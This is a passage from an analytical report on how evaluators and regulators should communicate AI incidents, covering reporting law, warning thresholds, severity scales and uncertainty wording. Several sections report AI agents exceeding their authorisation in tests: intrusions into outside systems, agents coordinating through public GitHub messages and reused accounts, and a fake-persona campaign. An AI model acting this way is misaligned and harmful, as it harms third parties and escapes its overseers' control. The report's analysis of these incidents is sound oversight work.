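This doesn't justify longer deadlines. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty for high-risk systems as, among other things, an early warning system, and a report that waits until the investigation ends can't serve that purpose. The laws should instead provide properly for revisions. The code of practice does this better than the American statutes because it requires updates, while in New York a developer that learns its first report was wrong "may file an amended report" but doesn't have to. Lawmakers have at least made early reports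 less risky to file. According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and New York's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The definitions leave larger gaps than the deadlines do, and July's intrusion might not have counted as a critical safety incident under New York's. Most of the state's categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and a catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. Otherwise, a model must have deceived its developer to get round the developer's controls. The deception must also materially raise the risk of a catastrophe and occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

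European law is vaguer about which incidents companies must report. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems", though the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), which broke the story, added that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. That month, Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, described a report that OpenAI did file but that the EU AI Act may not have required. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

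The public would learn little from these reports. New York exempts them from its public-records law and, from 2028, will publish only anonymised, combined information once a year. Evaluators and developers therefore still have to decide for themselves when to tell the public.

### When to speak

Suppose an evaluator suspects that a widely used AI agent is breaking into other companies' systems. Let p be the probability that the suspicion is right. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, such as customers switching off a harmless product, and M the cost of a missed warning, meaning the harm that a warning would have prevented. An evaluator that speaks pays F if it is wrong, an expected cost of (1 − p)F. If it stays silent, its expected cost is pM. Speaking is cheaper when

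(1 − p)F < pM, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M).

If a missed warning does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, M = 9F and the threshold is F / 10F, or 10%. If the two do equal harm, the threshold is 50%. The evaluator needs only the ratio of the two harms, not a value in pounds for either, and it can argue about that ratio with companies and the public long before it has a suspect.

If an evaluator issues a warning whenever it thinks there is at least a 10% chance that a danger is real, many of its warnings will be false alarms, including about nine in ten of those issued at exactly 10%. It should tell people this before it issues its first warning.

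This version leaves out the third option of waiting a day to read more logs. Let D be the extra harm from a day's delay if the suspicion is right. If the logs will show whether it is right, the expected harm from waiting is pD, so the evaluator should speak at once only when p > F / (F + D). If a day's delay would do only as much harm as a false alarm, D = F and the threshold rises from 10% to 50%.

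Suppose p = 20% and M is still 9F. If a day's delay in reporting a real attack causes a loss of D = F, the expected loss is 0.8F from speaking now, 1.8F from never speaking, and 0.2F from waiting, so the evaluator should wait. If the agent is spreading quickly and D is 6F, the expected loss from waiting is 1.2F and the evaluator should speak now. The logs won't always settle the matter. If they miss one real attack in ten and wrongly confirm one false suspicion in twenty, the expected loss from waiting when D = F rises from 0.2F to about 0.4F, which is still half that of speaking now.

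The damage done by a false alarm also depends on who hears it. If a private call to the companies at risk would prevent the same harm as a public warning, but a false alarm would do a tenth of the damage, the threshold for calling is 0.1F / (0.1F + 9F), or about 1%. An institution can therefore set several thresholds, and call possible victims on evidence that would not justify a press release. By this reasoning, the alert that OpenAI's staff examined on 27 June may have justified a few phone calls even if the staff thought an outside intrusion unlikely.

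F should include any loss of attention to later warnings. Tornadoes provide the best data on this, since about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger et al., 2015) surveyed people in a tornado-prone region and compared their answers with the National Weather Service's records. People's opinions of the warnings' accuracy partly reflected the service's actual record. Those who thought the warnings inaccurate trusted the service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter in response to a hypothetical warning. Inaccuracy includes tornadoes that struck without a warning, so an agency can't protect its credibility simply by withholding warnings.

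*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim et al., 2019), a survey of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, found that a county's actual share of false alarms predicted neither the share that residents perceived nor whether they reported taking protective action.

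Deaths are a better measure than survey answers, though areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that Simmons and Sutter could not fully control for. False alarms probably do some damage, and the threshold is fairly robust to uncertainty about how much. If lost credibility doubles the harm from a false alarm and M stays the same, the threshold rises from 10% to 2 / (2 + 9), or 18%.

AI warnings differ from tornado warnings in ways that could raise F further. Unlike a tornado warning, a warning about an AI agent usually casts suspicion on a named company, which can lose customers overnight. A suspicion about a model may also stay unresolved for months, whereas a family that sheltered from a tornado knows by morning whether it came.

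Speaking early may also help the speaker. Psychologists call it "stealing thunder" when people disclose bad news about themselves before someone else does. Kipling Williams and colleagues (1993) found that a criminal defendant's earlier convictions hurt him less with mock jurors when his own lawyer mentioned them first than when the prosecutor revealed them. In a study of companies in crisis, Laura Arpan and Donnalyn Pompper (2003) found that journalists considered a spokesperson more credible after early disclosure, but also took more interest in the story.

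Lara Dolnik and colleagues (2003) found that the advantage of disclosing first disappeared when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the defence was using a tactic on them. Disclosers also gain this advantage whether or not they deserve it, since the jurors in both groups learned of the same convictions. A developer could gain credit for admitting to an intrusion early while leaving out that its staff had missed the warning signs. An institution's rule should therefore specify what an early disclosure has to include, with high priority given to the date on which the institution first noticed the problem.

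### Forewarning

If most first assessments will change, the institution can say so in advance and explain why. The main experimental test of this idea comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when official advice on masks and other matters changed repeatedly. In *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021) began by measuring how much harm it did to remind people of those changes.

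In October 2020 the researchers recruited 300 people online, 190 in Canada and 110 in the United States. Everyone read four short passages on masks, distancing, transmission without symptoms and transmission by children. Half read versions that stressed how the advice or evidence had changed. In the mask passage, for example, they read that officials had advised against masks months ago and now recommended them. The other half read that officials had recommended masks months ago and still did. Everyone then rated scientists and public health authorities on scales from 1 to 7.

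Readers of the changing versions rated the health authorities' expertise 0.47 points lower and their trustworthiness 0.31 points lower, though the difference in trustworthiness narrowly missed statistical significance. In Canada, these readers were also less willing to download a contact-tracing app (2.41 out of 5, compared with 3.16), but in the United States the wording made no difference. The wording had no detectable effect on plans to get vaccinated, perhaps because more than 80% of participants already intended to.

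The second study tested the remedy on 1,399 Americans in November and December 2020. Half of them read a 98-word message before the passages. It explained that better evidence may replace the best evidence available today, so authorities who consistently follow the science will change their recommendations. It also asked readers to imagine themselves in the authorities' position.

| Average rating | Passages stressed | Without forewarning | With forewarning |
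|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities' expertise (1–7) | Consistency | 5.30 | 5.01 |
| | Change | 4.91 | 5.09 |
| Authorities' trustworthiness (1–7) | Consistency | 5.17 | 4.98 |
| | Change | 4.80 | 5.08 |
| Intention to get vaccinated (1–5) | Consistency | 3.81 | 3.79 |
| | Change | 3.62 | 3.87 |

Without the message, reading about change lowered the authorities' expertise rating by 0.39 points (a Cohen's d of about 0.28), but the drop disappeared when the message was included. The same happened for trustworthiness and vaccination plans, although the researchers treated the vaccination result as exploratory and it only just reached significance.

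Forewarning shrank the drop partly by lowering ratings among people who learned that advice had stayed the same. On the raw averages, those who read the message rated the authorities' expertise 0.29 points lower than those who didn't (5.01 against 5.30). Among people who learned that advice had changed, the message raised expertise ratings by 0.18 points. Forewarning would therefore improve expertise ratings on average only if the chance of a revision exceeded about 60%. For trustworthiness, the threshold is about 40%. These figures are rough, but assessments of AI incidents change so often that the chance of a revision should exceed both thresholds.

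Gretton and colleagues point out several limits. Their message came from researchers, and people might dismiss the same words from an official as an excuse, so they suggest that one person give the forewarning and another announce the change. Nearly all the changes in the passages were toward more caution, so it is unclear how people react when officials relax their advice. The study had no neutral version of the passages, so either the consistency or the change could have produced the difference. It also relied on self-reported opinions, plans and protective habits, collected in the same survey as the message, so it could not show what people later did.

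The message could also win an institution trust it does not deserve, because it was a general request to accept change. The experiment did not vary whether the earlier advice had been reasonable. An agency that miscounted its logs could say "our knowledge is evolving" just as easily as one that received new logs. A forewarning is more useful, and harder to abuse, if it predicts specific changes that readers can check.

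An evaluator with three of nine days of logs might write: "We have read a third of the logs, all of which the developer selected. The number of companies affected will probably rise, and our explanation may change. Our advice to switch the agent off will stand until at least Friday. We will publish again on Thursday at noon and list every change. If we find that we made a mistake, we will say so." The first two sentences explain why readers should expect revisions, and the last keeps the evaluator from presenting a correction as new evidence.

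The institution can put some of this in a standing policy and publish it before an incident. The policy could explain, for instance, that longer tests usually raise estimates of what a model can do. This would partly follow Gretton and colleagues' suggestion to separate the warning that something may change from the change itself. Few people read such policies before an incident, so the institution should repeat the main points in its first statement.

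### Severity scales

A severity scale lets an institution summarise an incident in one number, which journalists will repeat more often than anything else the institution publishes. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) runs from 1 (anomaly) to 7 (major accident), and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. No scale for AI incidents has comparable standing. Japan's use of INES after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 shows what can go wrong with such a scale.

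On 12 March, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency provisionally rated the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant 4. On 18 March it raised the rating to 5 for each of three reactors. On 12 April it replaced these with a single rating of 7 for the whole site, the same rating as Chernobyl. France's nuclear regulator had already rated the accident 6 in mid-March.

Most of the radioactive material had escaped in March, but the estimate of how much changed in April, when the rating rose from 5 to 7. Many people understandably thought the accident was getting worse. The agency now put the release at 370,000 terabecquerels, a measure of radioactivity, and Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission put it at 630,000. Level 7 starts at several tens of thousands, so even the lower figure was far above the boundary. The unit being rated had also changed, from one reactor to the whole site. AISI faced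 the same problem of units when it had to explain why 19 unauthorised actions by its agents were not 19 incidents.

Calling the rating "provisional" did little to prepare people, because they couldn't tell from it which way the number might move or why. A rating of "at least 5, with 7 possible until we have estimated the total release" would have been just as honest in March and needed less explanation in April. An AI evaluator that has read a third of the logs can likewise give a minimum rating and the highest level it can't yet rule out.

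Delay made the revision harder to defend. Seiji Shiroya, a member of the Nuclear Safety Commission, told The New York Times that an immediate rating of 7 could have caused panic. Fear of panic is a reason to word an announcement carefully, but it should not affect the rating. If officials lower or postpone a rating because of how people may react, the public can no longer trust it as a measurement. A rule that the rating must change within, say, 24 hours of the estimate crossing a boundary would give officials less room to delay.

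Japan did keep its safety orders separate from the INES scale. The government ordered people within 20 kilometres of the plant to leave on 12 March, when the rating was still 4. The INES manual warns against using ratings to decide on emergency measures. The same separation would suit AI incidents, since a regulator may need to order a shutdown before anyone can rate the damage.

Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated 7, the top of the nuclear accident scale, although Chernobyl released about 5.2 million terabecquerels, some 8 to 14 times as much as the Japanese estimates for Fukushima. If an AI safety institution publishes the underlying quantity next to its rating, such as the number of systems breached or people harmed, readers can compare two incidents in the top category.

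## Stating how uncertain an assessment is

When an institution publishes a count or a rating, it has to convey how far off the figure might be. It can give a range, add a sentence admitting doubt, choose a word such as "likely", or describe how good the evidence is. Psychologists have tested all of these on the public, mostly with statistics on topics such as unemployment and COVID-19.

### Ranges and vague sentences

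*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) provides much of the evidence on ranges, from five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, India's tigers or global temperature. In the unemployment text, one group read that an official report put the number of unemployed people in the UK at an estimated 1,484,000. A second group read the same sentence with a range added, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". Instead of a range, a third group read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower".

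The vague sentence lowered people's trust in both the number and the report's writers, while the range made no statistically significant difference to either. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Trust in the writers averaged 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, respectively.

In the first months of the pandemic, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Everyone read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Some also read "range between 10% and 34%", and others read that the percentage "could be somewhat higher or lower".

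| Change in trust, in standard deviations | Range: the number | Range: its source | Vague sentence: the number | Vague sentence: its source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, four online experiments pooled | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | −0.11 | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.19 | −0.09 |

Giving a range therefore lowers trust in the number slightly and trust in its source hardly at all. The result also held on a live news site. On 15 October 2019, van der Bles and colleagues showed BBC News readers one of three versions of an article about unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Their trust in the figure and in the statisticians behind it was about the same whether the article gave the rate as "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". These readers chose to take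 part and already thought well of the statisticians, so a more suspicious audience might react differently.

AI incidents are more contentious than unemployment figures. The closest test on a contentious subject used migration statistics and a sample matched to the British population. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures and the civil servants less than others did, but presenting the figures with a range affected them no differently from anyone else.

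The evidence is not unanimous. Kerr and colleagues cite another COVID-19 experiment, in which people who saw a forecast of deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists. In their own test of forecasts, on 2,309 people in Britain, a range did not lower trust in either the number or its source. The averages may also hide opposite reactions. The 2019 review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that between 25% and 49% of participants in earlier studies saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

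Ranges may do so little damage because many readers barely notice them. In the British experiment by Kerr and colleagues, some people read that about 555 people a day had died in the past week, and others also saw a range of 439 to 698. The two groups rated the figure as equally uncertain. In another of the unemployment experiments, van der Bles and colleagues quadrupled the width of the range, from 35,500 either side of the estimate to 142,000. This made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was.

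Even the widest of those ranges stayed within 10% of the estimate, so readers may have been right to give them little weight. But for trust to be warranted, a wide range should lower trust in the claim more than a narrow one, which won't happen if readers skip over the ranges. An institution can help by spelling out what the range means. For example, the uncertainty is harder to miss in "We have confirmed three companies, and the true number could be more than twice that" than in "Between three and eight companies."

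Small differences in format may also affect trust. In one experiment, "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" did not significantly lower trust in the number, but "116,000 (±99,000)" did, although both give the same information. Leaving out the central estimate also lowered trust. The evidence against the plus-or-minus sign is weak, because it did no detectable harm in the migration experiment, but writing out both ends of the range adds only a few characters.

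None of these experiments found that admitting uncertainty raised trust, so an institution probably won't gain trust by doing it. The better reason to give a range is that people can use it. The BBC article reported that unemployment had "unexpectedly" risen from 3.8% to 3.9%, and a reader who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" could work out that it might not have risen. A range may also help later, since Stedtnitz et al. found that giving one partly protected confidence in a vaccine when results were worse than expected but within the range.

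### Doubt about the evidence

All those experiments concern direct uncertainty. In three experiments with 6,489 people in Britain, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues found that admitting indirect uncertainty does lower trust in the claim (*The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, 2022). Doubt about logs that a developer selected is an example of indirect uncertainty.

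All participants read an estimate of how many people who tested positive for COVID-19 would die (eight in 100 in the first experiment). Some also read that the quality of the evidence was uncertain. They trusted the information less, by 0.24 standard deviations when the stated reason was disagreement among experts and 0.28 when it was a lack of data, and were less inclined to base decisions on it. In the second experiment, people who read that the quality of the evidence "could be high or could be low" did not assume it was good, and trusted the estimate 0.36 standard deviations less.

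Calling the evidence good had much less effect. In the third experiment, people who read that the evidence was high-quality trusted the estimate about as much as people who read nothing about its quality. In the second, mentioning expert agreement raised trust somewhat, but mentioning plentiful data did not raise it significantly.

Readers who see no comment on the quality of the evidence seem to treat it roughly as they would treat good evidence. If an evaluator has seen only a developer's selection of logs and doesn't say so, readers will therefore trust its count more than they should. An honest institution should want the drop in trust that comes from admitting this limitation.

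Schneider and colleagues found no significant difference between calling the evidence "low" quality with a reason and without one. With only about 300 people per version, though, they could easily have missed a small benefit. An AI evaluator should give the reason anyway. People who read only that "our evidence is of low quality" may just ignore the finding, but a journalist who reads that "the developer chose which logs we read" can ask the developer for the rest.

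The researchers asked about trust in the information, not in its source, so their results don't show whether an agency loses trust by being frank about uncertainty. A different experiment is mildly reassuring. In April 2021, 2,928 adults in Britain read either a persuasive message about COVID-19 vaccines or a balanced one that disclosed uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, according to The Communication Initiative. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that readers found the balanced message no less trustworthy, and that people with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found it slightly more so. But this message also set out benefits and risks and answered common misconceptions, so the disclosure about evidence may not explain the result.

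Openness can also work against something an institution wants. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) tested messages on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Disclosing a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to accept it either, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

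Disclosing a drawback is different from disclosing uncertainty, since an agency can be quite sure of bad news. The experiment is still useful for AI incidents, where officials may be tempted to play down what an agent did so that businesses keep using the product. A health agency that discloses a vaccine's drawback risks lowering vaccination, which may lead to deaths. An evaluator risks less by disclosing an AI model's drawbacks, because its job isn't to get people to use the model.

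### Probability words and ratings of evidence

A range works well for expressing uncertainty about a count, but many questions after an incident have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the agent guessed a password or whether other copies will do the same. Officials tend to answer these with words like "likely" and "possible", which people understand in very different ways.

The CIA analyst Sherman Kent discovered in 1951 that people can interpret the same expression of probability very differently. His office had written that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility", by which Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. A State Department official told him that he had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him what probability they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20%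 to 80%.

Two well-known standards are meant to solve this by assigning probabilities to words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses one, and American intelligence agencies use another, from a directive known as ICD 203. Some terms appear in both standards but have different probabilities in each.

| If the chance is | A fitting IPCC term | ICD 203 term |
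|---|---|---|
| 97% | Extremely likely | Almost certain |
| 85% | Likely | Very likely |
| 60% | About as likely as not | Likely |
| 40% | About as likely as not | Unlikely |
| 15% | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 3% | Extremely unlikely | Almost no chance |

The IPCC's "likely" covers everything from 66% to 100%, although its scale also has stronger terms for when the evidence supports them. The intelligence scale divides the range into seven bands that barely overlap, and its "likely" stops at 80%. Chances of 60% and 40% can get the same label on the first scale but opposite labels on the second. If a British evaluator adopted one scale and an American evaluator the other, their assessments could appear to disagree even if all their numbers matched.

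A published scale does not help readers who never look it up. In 2014 David Budescu and colleagues reported a study in 24 countries in which people read sentences from IPCC reports and put numbers on the probability terms in them. They took "very likely", which the IPCC defines as at least 90%, to mean much less than that, and "very unlikely" to mean more than the IPCC's maximum of 10%. Their readings came closer to the definitions when the sentences included the numbers. An institution that uses such words should therefore give the range every time, as in "likely (55–80%)", even though it looks fussy.

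Low probabilities need particular care. An evaluator that weighs the burden of a warning against the damage it could prevent might alert companies to a danger that has only a 10% chance of being real. ICD 203 would call that danger "very unlikely", and a company that reads those words may reasonably wonder why it was warned. It would be better to write: "We think there is about a one in ten chance that this is happening. We are warning you because the damage would be severe if it were."

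A likelihood, whether given as a word or a number, doesn't show how good the evidence is, so the IPCC and ICD 203 both provide for a separate rating of confidence. The IPCC bases this rating, which runs from very low to very high, on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. ICD 203 forbids analysts to state their confidence in the same sentence as a likelihood. This rule is sensible because "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" combines high confidence with a low likelihood, and a hurried reader may remember only "high" and "attack".

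The Admiralty Code, which military intelligence officers use, separately grades a source's reliability from A to F and the credibility of the particular report from 1 to 6. Separate grades suit AI incidents well because a developer may have an excellent record of describing its own systems and still supply a log that conflicts with all the other evidence. Public statements would need to put these grades into words, since few people will know what "B4" means.

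An evaluator might combine these tools by writing: "The agent probably guessed the password (55–80%). Our evidence for this is weak, because the developer chose the logs we read and we have not checked them against the originals." The first sentence gives the direct uncertainty and the second gives the indirect uncertainty. If the developer later hands over the full logs, the evaluator can raise its rating of the evidence without having to change the probability.

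### What nine runs out of 43 can show

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs during the July tests at the UK's AI Security Institute. That is 21%, but another 43 runs would probably have produced a different count.

The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, estimates how much of this could be luck. It collects all the underlying rates that could plausibly have produced nine cases in 43 runs. If p is the observed share, n the number of runs and z the multiplier for the chosen level of confidence (1.96 for 95%), the two ends of the interval are

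[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 9/43 and n = 43, the interval is 23.3% plus or minus 11.9 points, or about 11% to 35%. The simpler formula in most introductory textbooks gives 9% to 33%, which is close enough here, but it is unreliable when events are rare. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions in one of its 35 runs. The textbook formula gives a range of −3% to 8%, although a rate can't be negative. Wilson's formula gives 0.5% to 15%.

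The range of 11% to 35% is too narrow because the formula assumes that the runs did not affect one another, and they did. AISI reported in August that one agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, which later agents found and used. Some of the nine runs might have stayed within bounds if an earlier agent had not left this material.

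When runs influence one another, 43 of them contain less information than 43 independent ones. If, for illustration, they contained only as much as half that number of independent runs, the interval would widen to between 9% and 42%. Nobody can work out the right adjustment from the published totals. AISI could estimate it better by separately counting the runs in which the agent never came across anything another agent had left behind. In future tests, it could clear away everything an agent leaves behind before starting the next run.

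The Wilson interval accounts for chance, but not for the mix of runs behind the 21%. Agents broke the limits both in runs that AISI had set up wrongly and in runs where the agents had what they needed. The 21% is therefore an average over different situations, and it would change if AISI changed the mix.

The interval also does not cover ordinary use. AISI had removed the safeguards, left the internet open and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, conditions that don't apply when someone asks a public version of a Claude model to tidy a spreadsheet. Running the same test a million times would have shrunk the interval almost to a point, but AISI would still have learned only how often Mythos 5 misbehaves in that test.

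For the public, all this can fit into two sentences:

"In 9 of 43 attempts at a hacking test, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. Its safety filters were off and it had internet access. Because some attempts influenced others, repeating the test could give a quite different figure. The result also does not show how often the model would do this in ordinary use."

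The second sentence is vaguer than the experiments on ranges would support, because AISI has no defensible range to put there. Writing "between 11% and 35%" would suggest that it had one. That interval belongs in the technical report, next to the assumption of independence. The count of nine out of 43 at least shows readers that the sample was small.

The public version also avoids "a 21% risk", because readers need to know what the percentage refers to. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. Forecasters mean that it rains on three in ten days like tomorrow, but many people thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. Readers could just as easily take "a 21% risk" from Mythos 5 to mean one in five conversations, or one in five companies attacked. "In 9 of 43 attempts at a hacking test" is harder to misread.

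### Common failures

A blanket caveat applies the same doubt to every finding. OpenAI called its findings of 21 July preliminary, without distinguishing between them. Its statement that its own models had carried out the intrusion has held up, but METR and Redwood Research later disputed its explanation of what the models were looking for. Readers in July could not tell which claim was firmer, although OpenAI presumably had a good idea.

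A general caveat may do little to reduce trust in the speaker. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which a note that an estimate of Britain's GDP was "likely to be revised as updated information becomes available" had no effect on trust in its source. When van der Bles and colleagues added only the word "estimated" to a figure, people did not even think it more uncertain than the bare number. But caveats this general give nobody a reason to act differently. Like a forewarning, a caveat is more useful when it is specific: "We are sure which models were involved, but much less sure why they did it."

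False precision is the opposite mistake. Nine out of 43 is 20.93%, but an institution that publishes "20.9%" implies that it can distinguish that rate from 20.8%. One more affected run would have made it 23%, and one fewer 19%. "About one in five" is accurate enough for any decision that depends on the figure. Ranges can also be falsely precise, since "11.4% to 35.2%" suggests careful measurement when the method behind it rests on an assumption known to be false.

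The easiest mistake is to turn "we found no evidence of harm" into "there was no harm". AISI wrote in August that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm". The accompanying technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), used the slightly stronger wording "to the best of our knowledge, no real-world harm resulted". In a 23 October blog post introducing its study of Mythos 5's behaviour, AISI (2026) wrote of the July incident that "no real-world harm was caused".

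By then AISI had dropped the qualification. It may have had good grounds to do so after eleven more weeks of investigation, but it gave none in that sentence. A reader who compares the three statements can't tell whether AISI had learned something or an editor had tidied the prose. If AISI had learned something, it should have announced the change as a revision.

Whether an incident caused harm also depends on what counts as harm. A software maintainer had to fend off a campaign by fake personas, and AISI had to work with GitHub to clean up what the agents had left behind. Many people would call that a small harm. An institution can avoid arguing over the definition by listing the harms it looked for, such as stolen data, damaged systems or lost money, and reporting what it found for each.

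Finding no misbehaviour in a test is stronger evidence when the test includes more runs. AISI's test had 122 runs across seven models. The five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took no unauthorised actions, but they had only 44 of those runs, about nine each, which is too few to show that they are safe. If a model misbehaves in a share r of its runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. With nine runs, that chance falls below 5% only when r is above about 28%. A model that misbehaves in a quarter of its runs would still have about an 8% chance of a clean record.

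A search can also miss incidents outside its scope, as Anthropic's July scan missed the one that the company added in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). "We found three incidents in the 141,000 transcripts we searched" would have remained true after the fourth was found. An institution that reports finding no harm can likewise state what it checked and what it has yet to learn: "We have checked the agents' records and contacted the organisations they targeted, and found no stolen data or damaged systems. We have not heard back from two of those organisations."

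## Announcing that an assessment has changed

An evaluator will often have to replace even a carefully worded first assessment. Psychologists have simulated this in experiments where participants read an official statement, rate the speaker, learn that the statement was wrong, and rate the speaker again. Most of these experiments concern COVID-19.

### How people react when a statement turns out wrong

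In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2024) gave 800 people one of four versions of an invented statement in which a health authority reported no link between a new vaccine and heart muscle inflammation. One version admitted no uncertainty, one admitted it without giving a reason, and two explained it, either by saying that few people had received the vaccine so far or by saying that the authority's patient records were incomplete. Everyone then learned that new data did show a link. Trust in the authority held up better among people whose version had admitted uncertainty, and explaining the uncertainty did not appear to do any harm. In a 2024 Undark interview, *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication*, Charlotte Dries called the set-up very artificial and agreed that the study needed repeating on a sample less dominated by young, educated people.

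*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of stating the uncertainty in an estimate that later proves too high. In November 2020 the researchers asked 328 people in the UK to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. Half read "I can confirm that the vaccine is 60% effective", followed by a promise that the country would be able to lift restrictions. The other half read that the vaccine was "between 50% and 70% effective", that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that restrictions might end. Everyone then imagined looking up the most reliable research a week later and finding that the vaccine was closer to 40% effective.

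Both groups trusted the representative equally at first, although the researchers had expected the cautious announcement to do worse. After the 40% figure, trust fell in both groups, and it fell further among people who had read the confident announcement. Their trust was then 0.34 standard deviations lower than the other group's, but the study was small, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.55. With a gap of 0.34, a randomly chosen reader of the cautious announcement would trust the representative more than a randomly chosen reader of the confident one about 60% of the time. Plans to get vaccinated also fell further after the confident announcement.

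The cautious announcement helped even though 40% is outside its range. Its speaker had also been wrong, but by less and with less confidence. It is hard to tell which hedge helped, because the cautious version had a range, an explanation and several softer verbs, and the confident version had none of them.

*Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, reports a cleaner test on 2,165 people in the UK. Some saw a manufacturer's single estimate of how effective or how safe a vaccine was, and others saw the same estimate with a range. An update then put the figure at the bad end of that range. People who had seen a range for effectiveness were more willing to have the vaccine afterwards and more likely to say the new figure was what they had expected. Explaining why the estimate needed a range did no better than giving the range alone. The benefit was weaker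 for safety. The reported risk of serious side effects had tripled, from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, yet 36% of people who had seen only the single estimate said the update was in line with their expectations. The researchers suspect that both risks seemed tiny. They did not test whether the update changed trust in the manufacturer.

Admitting uncertainty doesn't seem to reduce trust much on average, so an institution probably loses little by doing so even if its first statement holds up. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source; 23 of the studies found no effect in either direction. However, a 2023 review, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, cites work by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner to argue that playing down uncertainty can help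 in the short run but hurt once the information changes. In the first days of an incident, an institution has every reason to expect the information to change.

These experiments varied the first statement and gave everyone the same news afterwards, so they are better evidence on how to word a first assessment than on how to word its replacement. In the experiment by Batteux and colleagues, the representative never announced the new figure, which came from outside research. The news was also always bad, and people may react differently when an evaluator finds that an incident was milder than it had thought.

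### When people remember the earlier position

*When guidance changes*, by Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey, describes an experiment that is closer to an actual revision. In early April 2020, the researchers recruited 1,900 Americans and reminded a randomly chosen group of them how President Trump had earlier played down the threat of coronavirus. They then showed all the participants the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)'s latest projection of coronavirus deaths. Those who had been reminded changed their own estimates less in response to the projection and reported lower trust in the government.

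The researchers explain this with a model in which people treat an official statement as a noisy signal. In a standard version of such a model, someone who starts with a guess g and hears an official figure a ends up believing

g + (a − g) × U / (U + N),

where U is the variance of her own guess, meaning how unsure she is of it, and N is the variance of the errors she expects in official figures. Suppose she guesses that two AI agents took part in an incident and an evaluator announces forty. If U and N are equal, she moves halfway, to 21. If a reminder of past inconsistency doubles N, she moves only a third of the way, to about 15. She hasn't rejected the new figure, but she ends up further from it than the evidence warrants if the evaluator is in fact reliable.

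Gretton and colleagues give two reasons for caution before treating this result as an argument for keeping quiet about the old position. The reminder showed a president playing down a danger that people could see for themselves, so participants may have been reacting to that rather than to the inconsistency. It is also unknown whether the result applies to speakers other than Trump. Gretton and colleagues' own experiments, which used health officials and scientists as speakers, suggest that the harm is real but that a forewarning can remove it.

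During a prominent incident, journalists and the companies involved will quote an institution's earlier statement whether or not the institution does. By quoting it too, the institution can at least put the old claim next to the reason for changing it. The president's earlier remarks came with no such reason.

### Why confidence costs more after an error

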